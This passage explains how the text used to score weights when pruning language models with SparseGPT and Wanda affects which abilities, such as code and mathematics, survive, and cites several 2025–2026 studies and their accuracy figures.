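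When SparseGPT used web pages as the scoring text, the pruned model kept most of its general ability but lost almost all of its ability to write code. A weight used mainly for code scores low on web pages, just as a neuron that responds to echoes would score low on close-microphone speech. Testing the pruned model only on commonsense questions would have missed the loss, because the choice of scoring text hardly affected those results. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on tests they had kept out of the main comparison.

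The choice of text mattered more for SparseGPT than for Wanda. Across the scoring texts in the main comparison, the average over the four abilities varied by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because SparseGPT uses the sample twice, to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. The invented three-weight example showed the same risk. But with Wanda, the model also lost most of its ability in code and mathematics whichever text was used, which left less room for the scores to differ. On Qwen2.5 7B, which lost less under Wanda, replacing C4 with the mixture gained 13.9 points with Wanda and 23.9 with SparseGPT.

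At lower sparsity, SparseGPT and Wanda can be about equally sensitive to the text used to score weights. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, removed half the weights of Llama 3 8B. Scoring the weights with mathematics questions instead of Wikipedia text raised mathematics accuracy from 19.2% to 23.6% with SparseGPT and from 18.4% to 22.9% with Wanda, but both pruned models lost about two points on commonsense questions and one on code. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the scoring text mattered a good deal for judging sentiment but little for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

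These comparisons mostly show how to lose less accuracy when pruning. Naim and colleagues found that Wanda and SparseGPT generally lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 models on particular tasks. One exception involves removing larger parts, called experts. Some language models contain many of these parallel sub-networks and use only a few for each token. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports preliminary results in which pruning experts raised MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 61.7% when the scoring text was web pages, and to 58.5% when it was mathematics problems.

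Among the results for removing single weights, light pruning came closest to a gain. When Xu and colleagues used Wanda with C4 to remove 20% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, general and commonsense performance fell by one or two per cent, while code rose by 1.2% and mathematics by 3.7%. This resembles Mitra and Franco's result, because code and mathematics are the abilities that web pages represent worst. The gain is small, however. If the dense model solves 500 of 1,000 mathematics problems, a 3.7% improvement is about 18 more. At 30% sparsity, mathematics performance was 12% worse than the dense model's. The comparison didn't test pruning below 20% or random deletion, so it can't show whether removing fewer weights would help more or whether low saliency contributed to the gain.
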